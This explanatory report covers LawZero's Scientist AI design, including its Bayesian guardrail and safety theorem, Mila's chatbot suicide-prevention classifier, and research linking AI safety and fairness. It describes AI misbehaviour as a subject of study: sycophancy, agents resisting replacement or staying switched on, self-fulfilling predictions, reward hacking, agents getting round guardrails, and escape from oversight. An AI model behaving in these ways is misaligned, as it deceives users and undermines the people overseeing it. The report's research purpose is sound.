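The second stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They use it to improve the model's reasoning, teach it to use software tools, and make its answers more acceptable to human raters. But raters can approve of an answer because it flatters them or because they missed a mistake, so a model trained on their approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Bengio notes that this has sometimes had tragic results, because a chatbot can strengthen a person's false beliefs.

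Other unwanted goals can follow from the tasks themselves, such as staying switched on, which Bengio had discussed in 2023. Several agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to communicate. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more serious as models get better at finding ways to reach their goals. When he writes that a model "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it did, and he makes no claim about consciousness.

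He presents these explanations as hypotheses. The one about flattery is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare how raters score pleasant and accurate answers. It is harder to tell whether an agent that resists replacement is copying human stories about survival or has worked out that replacement would stop it from finishing its task. LawZero aims to remove both imitation and rewards for approval, so its approach doesn't depend on the answer.

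### From a Mila idea to a LawZero project

The proposal first appeared in detail in February 2025, four months before LawZero's launch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. A chess program has the goal of winning, but a program can forecast rain without having any goal for the weather.

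Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. Besides guarding other systems, it could suggest explanations and experiments to human scientists and help researchers learn how to build even more capable AI safely.

Bengio and colleagues planned two versions. The first, a guardrail made by giving an existing AI model extra training, could be ready sooner. But it would start from a model that had already learned by imitating people, which is part of the problem LawZero wants to solve. The second, more ambitious version would be a new system trained from scratch.

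Twelve of the thirteen people who wrote the 2025 paper listed Mila as an affiliation. The main follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), has sixteen authors. Ten listed LawZero and only three listed Mila, although the paper acknowledges Mila's support. Judging by these affiliations, most of the work on Scientist AI had moved out of the institute in less than a year and a half.

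### How would Scientist AI work?

The first step is to separate "someone said X" from "X is true". Ordinary language models learn from both in the same way. For Scientist AI, software would label most text as a claim by a particular person or organisation, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would be recorded as something the society said in 2025.

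The system then has to explain why people said these things. It must always consider the possibility that a claim is true, but the speaker might also be lying or mistaken. Suppose the data contain hospital records, doctors' warnings about smoking and old denials by tobacco companies. The hypothesis that smoking causes cancer explains both the records and the warnings, and the companies' financial interests explain the denials. A system that only imitated the texts could produce either a warning or a denial, depending on whom it imitated.

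The second step is to keep several hypotheses in play and weigh them. Scientist AI would use Bayesian reasoning, in which the weight of a hypothesis depends on how simple it is and how well it predicts the data:

weight of a hypothesis ∝ simplicity × probability of the data if the hypothesis is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A simpler hypothesis here is one with a shorter description. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so ten extra bits make the weight 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times smaller. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this would count against hypotheses containing a hidden agenda, because the agenda lengthens the description without helping to explain the data.

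To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of the different hypotheses' predictions. There are far too many hypotheses to check, so a component called the Explainer would propose the relevant ones and the predictor would estimate how likely each is to be true. People could inspect these explanations along with the answer.

The weak point is that the Explainer might never generate the right hypothesis. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors compared the problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Someone who has found ten high peaks can't be sure there isn't an eleventh. A guardrail could likewise underestimate a danger because the Explainer never generated the hypothesis that would reveal it.

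**Training that ignores consequences.** The third step is meant to stop the system from using its answers to influence the world. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank's customers read this and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. If developers rewarded the AI for predictions that turned out to be right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

LawZero would therefore train each version on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people see its answers. Developers couldn't choose between versions on that basis either. They could add the bank's failure to the data for a later version, but only as one more event to explain. Bengio and colleagues call this property "consequence invariance" and a predictor trained this way "disinterested".

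Companies would find this rule hard to follow because they normally release a product, see which version customers prefer, and develop that one further. Doing this with Scientist AI would bring back the reward for pleasing people.

The last step is the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, or another AI system carries out an action, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer or action would increase the chance of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the program blocks the answer or action. The guardrail does take consequences into account, but through a rule that people have written and can check.

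### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent at a hospital wants to delete some old files to free up space. The predictor has two hypotheses about the files:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance that deletion harms a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unused copies | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| A machine still uses the files to set drug doses | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average chance of harm is:

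(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0009 + 0.02 = 0.0209

About 96 per cent of this risk comes from the less likely hypothesis. A system that considered only the more likely one would report a risk of 0.001, about a twentieth of the average.

If the hospital sets a limit of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion, but one that uses the worst plausible hypothesis blocks it, because 0.2 is above the limit. The second guardrail is closer to what Bengio and colleagues wanted in 2025, which was to be able to reject an action that was dangerous under only some "sufficiently plausible" interpretations of a safety rule.

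Someone still has to decide what "plausible" means. If the hospital ignores hypotheses with a weight below 0.15, the second guardrail allows the deletion. If it considers every hypothesis with a weight above 0.00001, nearly every action will kill a patient under some far-fetched hypothesis. The guardrail would then block so much that the staff would probably turn it off.

The 2026 version uses the averaged prediction but compares it with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose the full server has a 0.01 chance of crashing and harming a patient if nobody deletes the files. The odds of harm are 1 to 99 without the deletion and about 1 to 47 with it, so the deletion roughly doubles them. The guardrail measures this increase by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, which gives about 0.75. It would block the deletion if the designers had set the limit at 0.5 and allow it if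 they had set it at 1.

### What did Bengio's team prove?

With unlimited computing power, the predictor should approach the probabilities that the data and its starting assumptions justify. Real training has to stop earlier, so the predictor is imperfect. The main result of the 2026 paper concerns the possibility that the predictor's mistakes might happen to hide a serious danger from the guardrail.

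Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a limit chosen by its designers. They prove that, under certain assumptions:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. If *C* were a million, the limit would be 1 and would offer no protection.

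The proof is short. If the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R* in every group, it can't be higher than that overall. Showing that *R* and *C* are small is the difficult part, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements.

The argument about *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and his co-authors imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, a subject close to the first project of Mila's AI Safety studio. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

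The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because one neural network produces all the answers. A guardrail that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could approve thousands of flattering replies because of that single error. Bengio and his co-authors answer that such a broad error would usually clash with other things the system has learned, and training would penalise the contradictions. This is fairly convincing for a complicated plot to escape human control, which needs many different deceptions, but weaker for a harm that one simple blind spot could cause.

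They argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards answers for their consequences, so nothing pushes it towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, for instance if the settings that make a predictor accurate also tend to make it underestimate one kind of harm.

Several other assumptions limit what the theorem can promise:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to cause harm.
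- The guardrail would work well enough with an ideal predictor. This isn't automatic, because many answers that are acceptable one by one could add up to a disaster.
- Blocking an answer is the safe choice. That may be false in an emergency ward, where a doctor needs the answer quickly.

The theorem also measures danger by what the data support, which can differ from what is true. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, even an ideal predictor could let an agent release it. The theorem does not cover people misusing an honest predictor, or honest mistakes that follow no coordinated pattern.

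LawZero (2026) acknowledged most of these limits when it announced the paper, and described the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. But it also said there was "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which is stronger than what the team proved. The theorem doesn't show that a predictor trained this way would be as useful as a leading AI model. The paper treats that as a separate question, which depends on engineering that still has to succeed.

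### What would test the design?

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Everything else in the design depends on the software that separates claims from facts. The paper specifies what this software must achieve but doesn't give a complete method for doing it.

Bengio and colleagues propose some tests. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by accuracy and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many, *R* would be too large and the safety argument would fail. *R* might still be too large even if they found none, because they could have searched in the wrong places.

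In a simpler test, researchers would ask the system about "X" and "someone said X" and check that it treats the two differently. They could also translate or rephrase a question to see whether the answer stays the same. Or they could retrain an existing language model with LawZero's method and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. This would be cheaper than starting from scratch, but a good result would be only indirect evidence about the full design.

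Scale is another problem. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had used the relevant methods for weighing hypotheses only on short theories in particular fields, with neural networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. A method that can sort through a few dozen possible causes of a disease might not be able to handle all the ways an agent's code could cause harm.

The most useful early result would be a fair comparison between a LawZero guardrail and an ordinary one. Both could check the same thousand actions by AI agents, with each set to block the same number of harmless actions. If the LawZero guardrail caught clearly more of the harmful ones, companies would have a reason to use it even if they doubted the theory behind it.

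### Could someone turn the predictor into an agent?

Scientist AI could easily be turned into an agent, because a program could keep asking it what to do next and carry out the answers. Bengio gave this warning about a safe "oracle" in 2023, and the 2025 paper accepts that it applies to Scientist AI too.

A second copy of Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, checking each question and answer and refusing to help with a plan to build a weapon. But someone who stole the system could remove the guardrail, so preventing misuse also depends on security and law. Bengio and colleagues say technical solutions alone can't deal with these risks.

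LawZero therefore faces the usual dilemma of open-source AI. If it published the complete system, anyone could turn it into an agent without safeguards, but if it kept the system private, the public would have to trust LawZero and anyone else with access.

LawZero also intends to build its own agents, and said in July 2026 that its current research included adding agentic abilities to the predictor. The agents' goals would be in separate code that people can read, and the guardrail would check each action. Such agents are easier to oversee than ones whose goals are hidden in a neural network, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so they would need a separate safety argument.

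### Would other companies use it?

AI companies are competing to sell agents that do useful work, and a system that only gives probabilities may look like a poor substitute. Bengio and his co-authors reply that predictions are valuable in themselves, especially in science, and that ordinary software can carry out any necessary actions. They also hope that a safer way to get the benefits of AI would make it easier for countries to agree to limit dangerous kinds of AI.

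The guardrail is easier to sell, since a company could add it to its existing agents. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced systems. But according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI may find a way round it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the largest AI companies. Even its promised government funding may not be enough, because computing power is expensive and the full design has to be built from scratch.

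LawZero could get round this by persuading a large company to train the system, or by persuading governments to require independent guardrails. Either way, its success would depend as much on other people's decisions as on its own research.

### Who defines harm, and could it include discrimination?

The guardrail's designers must define, in ordinary language, the harm it should prevent, and that harm must be something that either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition good enough to withstand a powerful AI system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They reply that their definition can be imperfect because nobody trains the predictor to achieve or avoid the harm, so its training doesn't encourage it to look for loopholes. The predictor can also consider several meanings of an unclear phrase and take the dangerous ones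 into account.

That works better for a predictor on its own than for a guardrail around someone else's agent, because the agent may have goals and could well look for actions that cause damage without meeting the definition.

The mathematics allows designers to count discrimination as a harm. They could define the harm as "over a year, this hiring program invites qualified women to interview at less than 80 per cent of the rate for equally qualified men". This is the same kind of condition as the fairness constraints in Golnoosh Farnadi's work. Separating claims from facts could also help, because a system that records "a manager wrote that women are poor leaders" as the manager's opinion should be less likely to repeat it as a fact.

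But honest prediction can be unfair. Suppose a company has always passed over women for promotion, and its hiring program uses Scientist AI to estimate how likely a female applicant is to be promoted there. An accurate estimate would be low. If the program uses this estimate to choose whom to hire, it continues the discrimination. The designers would have to recognise this as a harm and set the guardrail to block it.

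Discrimination also tends to build up over many small decisions. In another invented case, each unfair rejection raises the natural logarithm of the odds of the yearly harm by 0.01, and the guardrail blocks only increases of 0.05 or more, so it would allow every rejection. If the increases added up, 500 rejections would raise the logarithm by 5 and multiply the odds by about 148. The designers could set a limit for the whole year, but the 2026 paper leaves open how to divide it among individual decisions. Blocking an answer also affects the applicant, who doesn't get an interview without a reply.

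Bengio and colleagues give three examples of harm: escape from human oversight, the accumulation of money or power, and severe damage to chatbot users' mental health. The last is close to a present harm, so the method isn't only for distant catastrophes. But the paper doesn't define discrimination or test whether the guardrail could prevent it. Neither Farnadi nor AJung Moon co-wrote either paper.

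## Do safety and fairness researchers inside Mila work together?

Safety and fairness researchers at Mila seem to have worked together only occasionally. The best example is a 2023 paper on AI agents, which uses fairness research to anticipate how people might lose control of AI. Some safety researchers stayed at Mila after LawZero's launch and could still work with colleagues there who study discrimination. Catherine Régis, a law professor at Mila, helps direct a national programme that funds both kinds of research, though mostly in separate projects.

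### What does Mila mean by safety?

Mila's own safety team works on a present harm. Mila launched the AI Safety Studio on 10 October 2025, World Mental Health Day, with a project to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide among young people (Mila, 2025). The studio's first product is a filter for today's chatbots. The studio also plans to test how chatbots behave over long conversations and to research how to align language models with human values, the problem that worries Bengio most.

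When Simona Gandrabur, who leads the studio, joined Mila in summer 2025, she suggested redirecting the studio's existing research towards chatbots' effects on mental health, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said. The studio could change course quickly because it belongs to Mila, whereas professors choose their own subjects.

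The protections that chatbot companies build into their models tend to wear down over long and intensive use, according to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*. Gandrabur's team therefore builds filters outside the chatbot that check what passes between it and the user. LawZero is also building external guardrails.

In March 2026 the studio held a week-long national hackathon, which Mila organised with Bell Canada, the computing firm Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, a helpline for young people (Mila, 2026). The organisers planned for AI specialists to work with mental health professionals, using invented conversations to find where safeguards fail.

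Liminal, one of the teams, reported that the example classifier supplied for the event had a recall of 0.095, so it caught fewer than one in ten of the cases it should have. The classifier was a starting point for the teams to improve on, and nobody outside Liminal seems to have reviewed the team's report. Liminal also pointed out that a filter has to tell a real crisis from a teenager who is "dying of boredom".

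In June Mila announced a partnership with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that makes open-source safety software. On 9 July Mila (2026) and ROOST released an early version of their Suicide Prevention Guardrail, which any developer can add to a chatbot. Bengio appears in the announcement's photograph with Valérie Pisano and the ROOST team, but the text doesn't mention LawZero.

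### How the suicide-prevention guardrail works

The guardrail is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* explains that it uses BERT, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. After the chatbot composes an answer, the guardrail reads that answer by itself and estimates how likely it is to encourage suicide or self-harm, or to give instructions. The developer decides how high the estimate must be before the chatbot withholds the answer. A stricter setting catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

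Mila trained the classifier on synthetic examples that an AI model wrote from a set of prompts. ROOST published the prompts so that other people can produce similar data or adapt the method to another language. Real conversations would be better, but Gandrabur told BetaKit that her biggest challenge was finding real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis, often over months.

On 1,200 synthetic examples that the team had kept out of training, the guardrail had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of dangerous answers that the guardrail catches):

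F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.99 means that both must be at least 0.98. But the test examples were synthetic too, so the guardrail may partly have learned to recognise the style of the model that wrote them. On a smaller set of indirect and coded cases, written by hand, recall was around 0.89, so about one dangerous answer in nine got through. ROOST says recall was still consistently better than that of general-purpose filters on this subject, and that the team has yet to confirm that the data work for real chatbot answers.

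The announcement gives no separate false-alarm rate and refers readers to the model's documentation. The rate matters because, as with Infrared, nearly everything the filter screens is harmless, and some of the answers it wrongly blocks might be what a distressed person needed to read. University Affairs reported that a review after one year would measure false positives and the number of cases in which the filters correctly detected distress.

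The guardrail also has no access to the rest of the conversation. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion a little more each day could do serious damage without writing an answer that looks dangerous by itself. Mila expects later tools to assess longer conversations and users' messages.

Fairness researchers could help here. ROOST plans multilingual versions, and a filter may work less well in some languages or dialects than in others. The team could check this by measuring recall separately for each, much as an auditor compares a face recognition system's errors across skin tones. Golnoosh Farnadi's EQUAL Lab would be an obvious partner. This would be a real collaboration between safety and fairness researchers, but still on a present harm.

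### Who still studies catastrophic risk at Mila?

David Krueger, the former student who had urged Bengio to take AI's dangers seriously, was at Cambridge when Bengio began warning about them publicly. He is now an assistant professor at Université de Montréal, and Mila lists him as a core academic member. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so Mila has a professor with long-term funding who works on catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on LawZero.

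In January 2025, Krueger and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles one by one, the people in charge would have less reason to listen. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less to fear from a general strike.

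Voters could notice this and pass laws to stop it, so the outcome isn't inevitable. But Krueger and his co-authors worry that any country or company that held back would fall behind its competitors, and that people who lost economic power would find it harder to keep political power. Though the argument is about existential risk, it deals with bargaining power and institutions, which also interest people who study inequality. People with little money or political influence would probably lose out first. The argument would be a good subject for a joint project at Mila, and a better one than a sudden takeover by a rogue AI.

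Bengio also co-leads the AI Safety and Alignment research group at IVADO, which has several partner universities and isn't part of Mila. The group's existence shows that safety research stayed in Montreal's universities, but we can infer little from it about who works with whom inside Mila.

Bengio also kept a safety project at Mila. In June 2025, the month he launched LawZero, he received C$100,000 to find the hidden reasons behind what language models produce and to check how accurate they are. The eventual aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Gauthier Gidel, another Mila professor, received the same amount to develop automated attacks that reveal language models' weaknesses. A company could use his method to learn how users might get weapons advice from its model, and perhaps racist abuse.

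### What does the new scientific director want?

Hugo Larochelle has not made either fairness or catastrophic risk a special priority. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* that Larochelle was encouraging professors and students to do "AI and x" research, which combines AI with another field. His own example is work with an ecologist and a doctoral student on software that identifies and counts trees in drone footage. Investors could use it to check that a forest meant to store carbon has actually been planted.

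He also wants academics to do basic research that companies neglect, such as how to train AI with much less energy or build systems that keep learning. His other interests include health care, AI literacy and responsible adoption of AI. These priorities are close to Mila's older social-impact work and very different from Bengio's.

The "x" could be law or sociology, so Larochelle's approach allows joint work on AI's dangers, though he doesn't seem to be asking for it specifically. According to Hemmadi, the scientific director decides who can be affiliated with Mila and encourages researchers to collaborate. Larochelle can't assign anyone a subject, but he could bring the two fields closer over several years by admitting people who work on both.

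### A paper that combined the two fields

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues tried to anticipate the damage AI agents might do. They presented the paper at FAccT, a leading conference for fairness research, and addressed it to that community.

Four of the 22 authors gave Mila as an affiliation: Alan Chan, Rebecca Salganik, Maryam Molamohammadi and Shalaleh Rismani. Later that year, in TIME, Chan defended the statement on extinction. Rismani has studied measures of AI ethics and later helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. So people from both sides of the argument had to agree on a text.

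They describe four characteristics that make a system more "agentic":

- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it acts on the world without a person checking each step.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

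A search engine has little of this, because someone who wants a summary of the research on a subject still has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary. An agent could do all of that after a single request. Independence alone doesn't make a system an agent. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent because it can only make its product in the way its designers intended.

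Many fairness researchers dislike calling software an "agent" because a company could then blame the software for the company's decisions. Chan and his co-authors answer that people remain responsible, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who harms a customer, even though the employee acted independently. They add that anyone who rules out agency in machines will fail to notice when people are handing control to machines.

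The paper then connects harms that fairness researchers knew about to ones that safety researchers feared. Some damage is slow and spread across society. A rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to higher rents across the United States, although no individual price would have looked alarming. Systems that plan ahead could make this worse. For example, a recommendation program trained to keep people watching for months could be rewarded for changing what they like.

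Power could also move away from the public. It might pass to a "coding elite" of software developers, investors and technology executives, or people might hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is really in charge. Chan and colleagues described this gradual loss of control nearly two years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and treated it as an extension of fairness researchers' long-standing concern with power.

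Finally, agents might behave in ways that nobody predicted. In one well-known case, an AI system learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. Similar behavior could be disastrous in finance or health care. Chan and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which more training by trial and error made a language model more likely to express a desire not to be switched off. They warn against overstating this result, because a model may never act on a goal it expresses.

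Several of the paper's remedies come from fairness research. Auditors have exposed discrimination in systems that companies were already using, and some companies then improved them. Auditing a powerful agent after release might be too late, so the paper proposes small trials and simulations beforehand. It also suggests adapting the standard documents in which developers describe a model's data and limits. Governments could also ban systems above some level of agency from sectors such as health care and criminal justice, a remedy similar to what fairness researchers sought when they campaigned against programs that claim to predict criminality.

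*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* is joint work in the sense that matters most here, because it addresses both discrimination and loss of control and uses ideas from one to think about the other. It is mainly an argument, with no experiments and no test that could measure the two together.

The paper is also weak evidence that Bengio's turn brought Mila's researchers together. Its first version appeared in February 2023, before he signed the pause letter, and he, Farnadi and AJung Moon weren't among its authors. Fourteen authors were at Cambridge and four at Mila. But Chan, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj did most to shape the project's direction. Krueger and Maharaj, who was then in Toronto, have since become core members of Mila, so the institute now has two professors who have led work of this kind.

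### Catherine Régis and the national safety programme

Régis links the two groups in a different way. She helped write the Montreal Declaration, commented on Bengio's first essay about rogue AI, and studies health law and human rights. In December 2024, CIFAR named her and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the Vector Institute, co-directors of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*). CIFAR's profile page, *Catherine Régis*, still listed her as co-director in July 2026. The co-directors chair the council that sets priorities and decides who gets funding.

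The programme has C$27 million in federal money. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that it planned to begin with known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, discrimination and threats to privacy, instead of existential risk. The council used Bengio's International AI Safety Report to help choose its first topics. CIFAR describes the programme's scope as "both short- and long-term risks" of the most advanced AI.

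Its first ten grants, worth C$100,000 each, went to researchers including Bengio and Gidel. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes all ten, five of which involve researchers from Mila. Their subjects range from false information in the databases behind search tools to the safety of self-driving cars. None of the ten descriptions mentions discrimination.

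In one of the five, Jackie Cheung, an associate scientific director of Mila, and Jin Guo of McGill are studying how programmers can keep control of AI that writes code. They plan to interview programmers and design the controls with them. Social-impact researchers often consult users this way, and keeping people in charge of AI is a central aim of safety research. A joint project on fairness or catastrophe could copy this combination, though this project is about neither.

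The programme's next round of funding, in November 2025, added work on discrimination. It gave two research networks C$700,000 each over two years, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. One deals with AI-generated material in court and the other with bias against dialects. The dialect network's grant is seven times the size of Bengio's, though it runs for twice as long and has a second funder.

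Four Canadian projects then took up work closer to Bengio's concerns, joining a British-led alignment programme in February 2026 with up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That brought the total to sixteen. A later round on AI's social effects covers subjects such as Indigenous data and protecting democracy from biased persuasion, and CIFAR lists Jean-François Godbout of Mila among the round's researchers.

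The programme also helps fund Mila's AI Safety Studio, which CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) lists among the programme's first-year projects. So the same public programme has funded two separate projects, one for Gandrabur's team to build a guardrail for chatbots and one for Bengio to work towards a guardrail for AI agents.

Régis and Papernot are responsible for both safety and fairness and have a shared budget for the two fields, which is evidence of integration. But the budget belongs to a national programme, not to Mila, and most of the grants go to projects that each address a single problem. A call for proposals that required a fairness researcher and a safety researcher to apply together would do more to change how people at Mila work.

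### Why a shared web page is weak evidence

Mila's responsible AI page lists two publications in a row: the paper on spreading information fairly through a network, and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Bengio published with Geoffrey Hinton and others. Research on bias and research on controlling AI also appear in neighbouring paragraphs.

The shared heading shows that Mila's communications staff regard both papers as responsible AI. It doesn't indicate whether Mila's safety and fairness researchers work together, because an editor can group two papers without asking the researchers, who may never have met. The fairness paper doesn't deal with extreme risk at all.

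### How separate are the two fields elsewhere?

Safety and fairness researchers have limited contact outside Mila too. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They use "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and present social harms, and "safety" to mean technical work on making AI robust and controllable, as well as work on existential risk.

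They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that had matched by accident. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609, or 9.5 per cent, used both. The researchers then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

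About 83 per cent of the co-authorship links joined authors from the same field. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

They also found that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But most academic networks have a few very well-connected people, and the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with a split between safety and ethics.

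Another reason to doubt the classification is that just over half of the 4,564 authors had used both kinds of terms in their papers. This suggests that the boundary is less sharp than the 83 per cent figure implies, although a single keyword could be enough to count, so these authors are not necessarily experts in both fields. Roytburg and Miller also complain that major safety reports have largely neglected bias, citing the January 2025 International AI Safety Report. Their complaint fits the 2026 edition much better.

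Still, the finding that the two groups mostly publish separately is plausible and rests on a large sample. The pair recommend shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model treats different groups of people fairly while someone tries to break its safeguards. They also want conferences to encourage papers co-written by technical and social scientists.

They don't break down their main results by institution, so the 83 per cent figure can't be applied to Mila. *What holds AI safety together*, a post by social science doctoral students on the forum LessWrong, maps institutions using 200 safety papers, but it has no comparison with fairness research and so can't supply a figure for Mila either. It found that people with more than one affiliation were especially important in holding the safety network together, which makes Bengio's positions at both Mila and LawZero look less unusual.

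Someone could fairly easily measure Mila in the same way. Roytburg and Miller kept about 6 per cent of the papers they collected. If Mila's 725 articles in a year followed the same pattern, about 46 would concern safety or ethics, and only four or so would use the language of both. With so few papers, a researcher could read them all to see which ones combine the two subjects, instead of relying on keywords.
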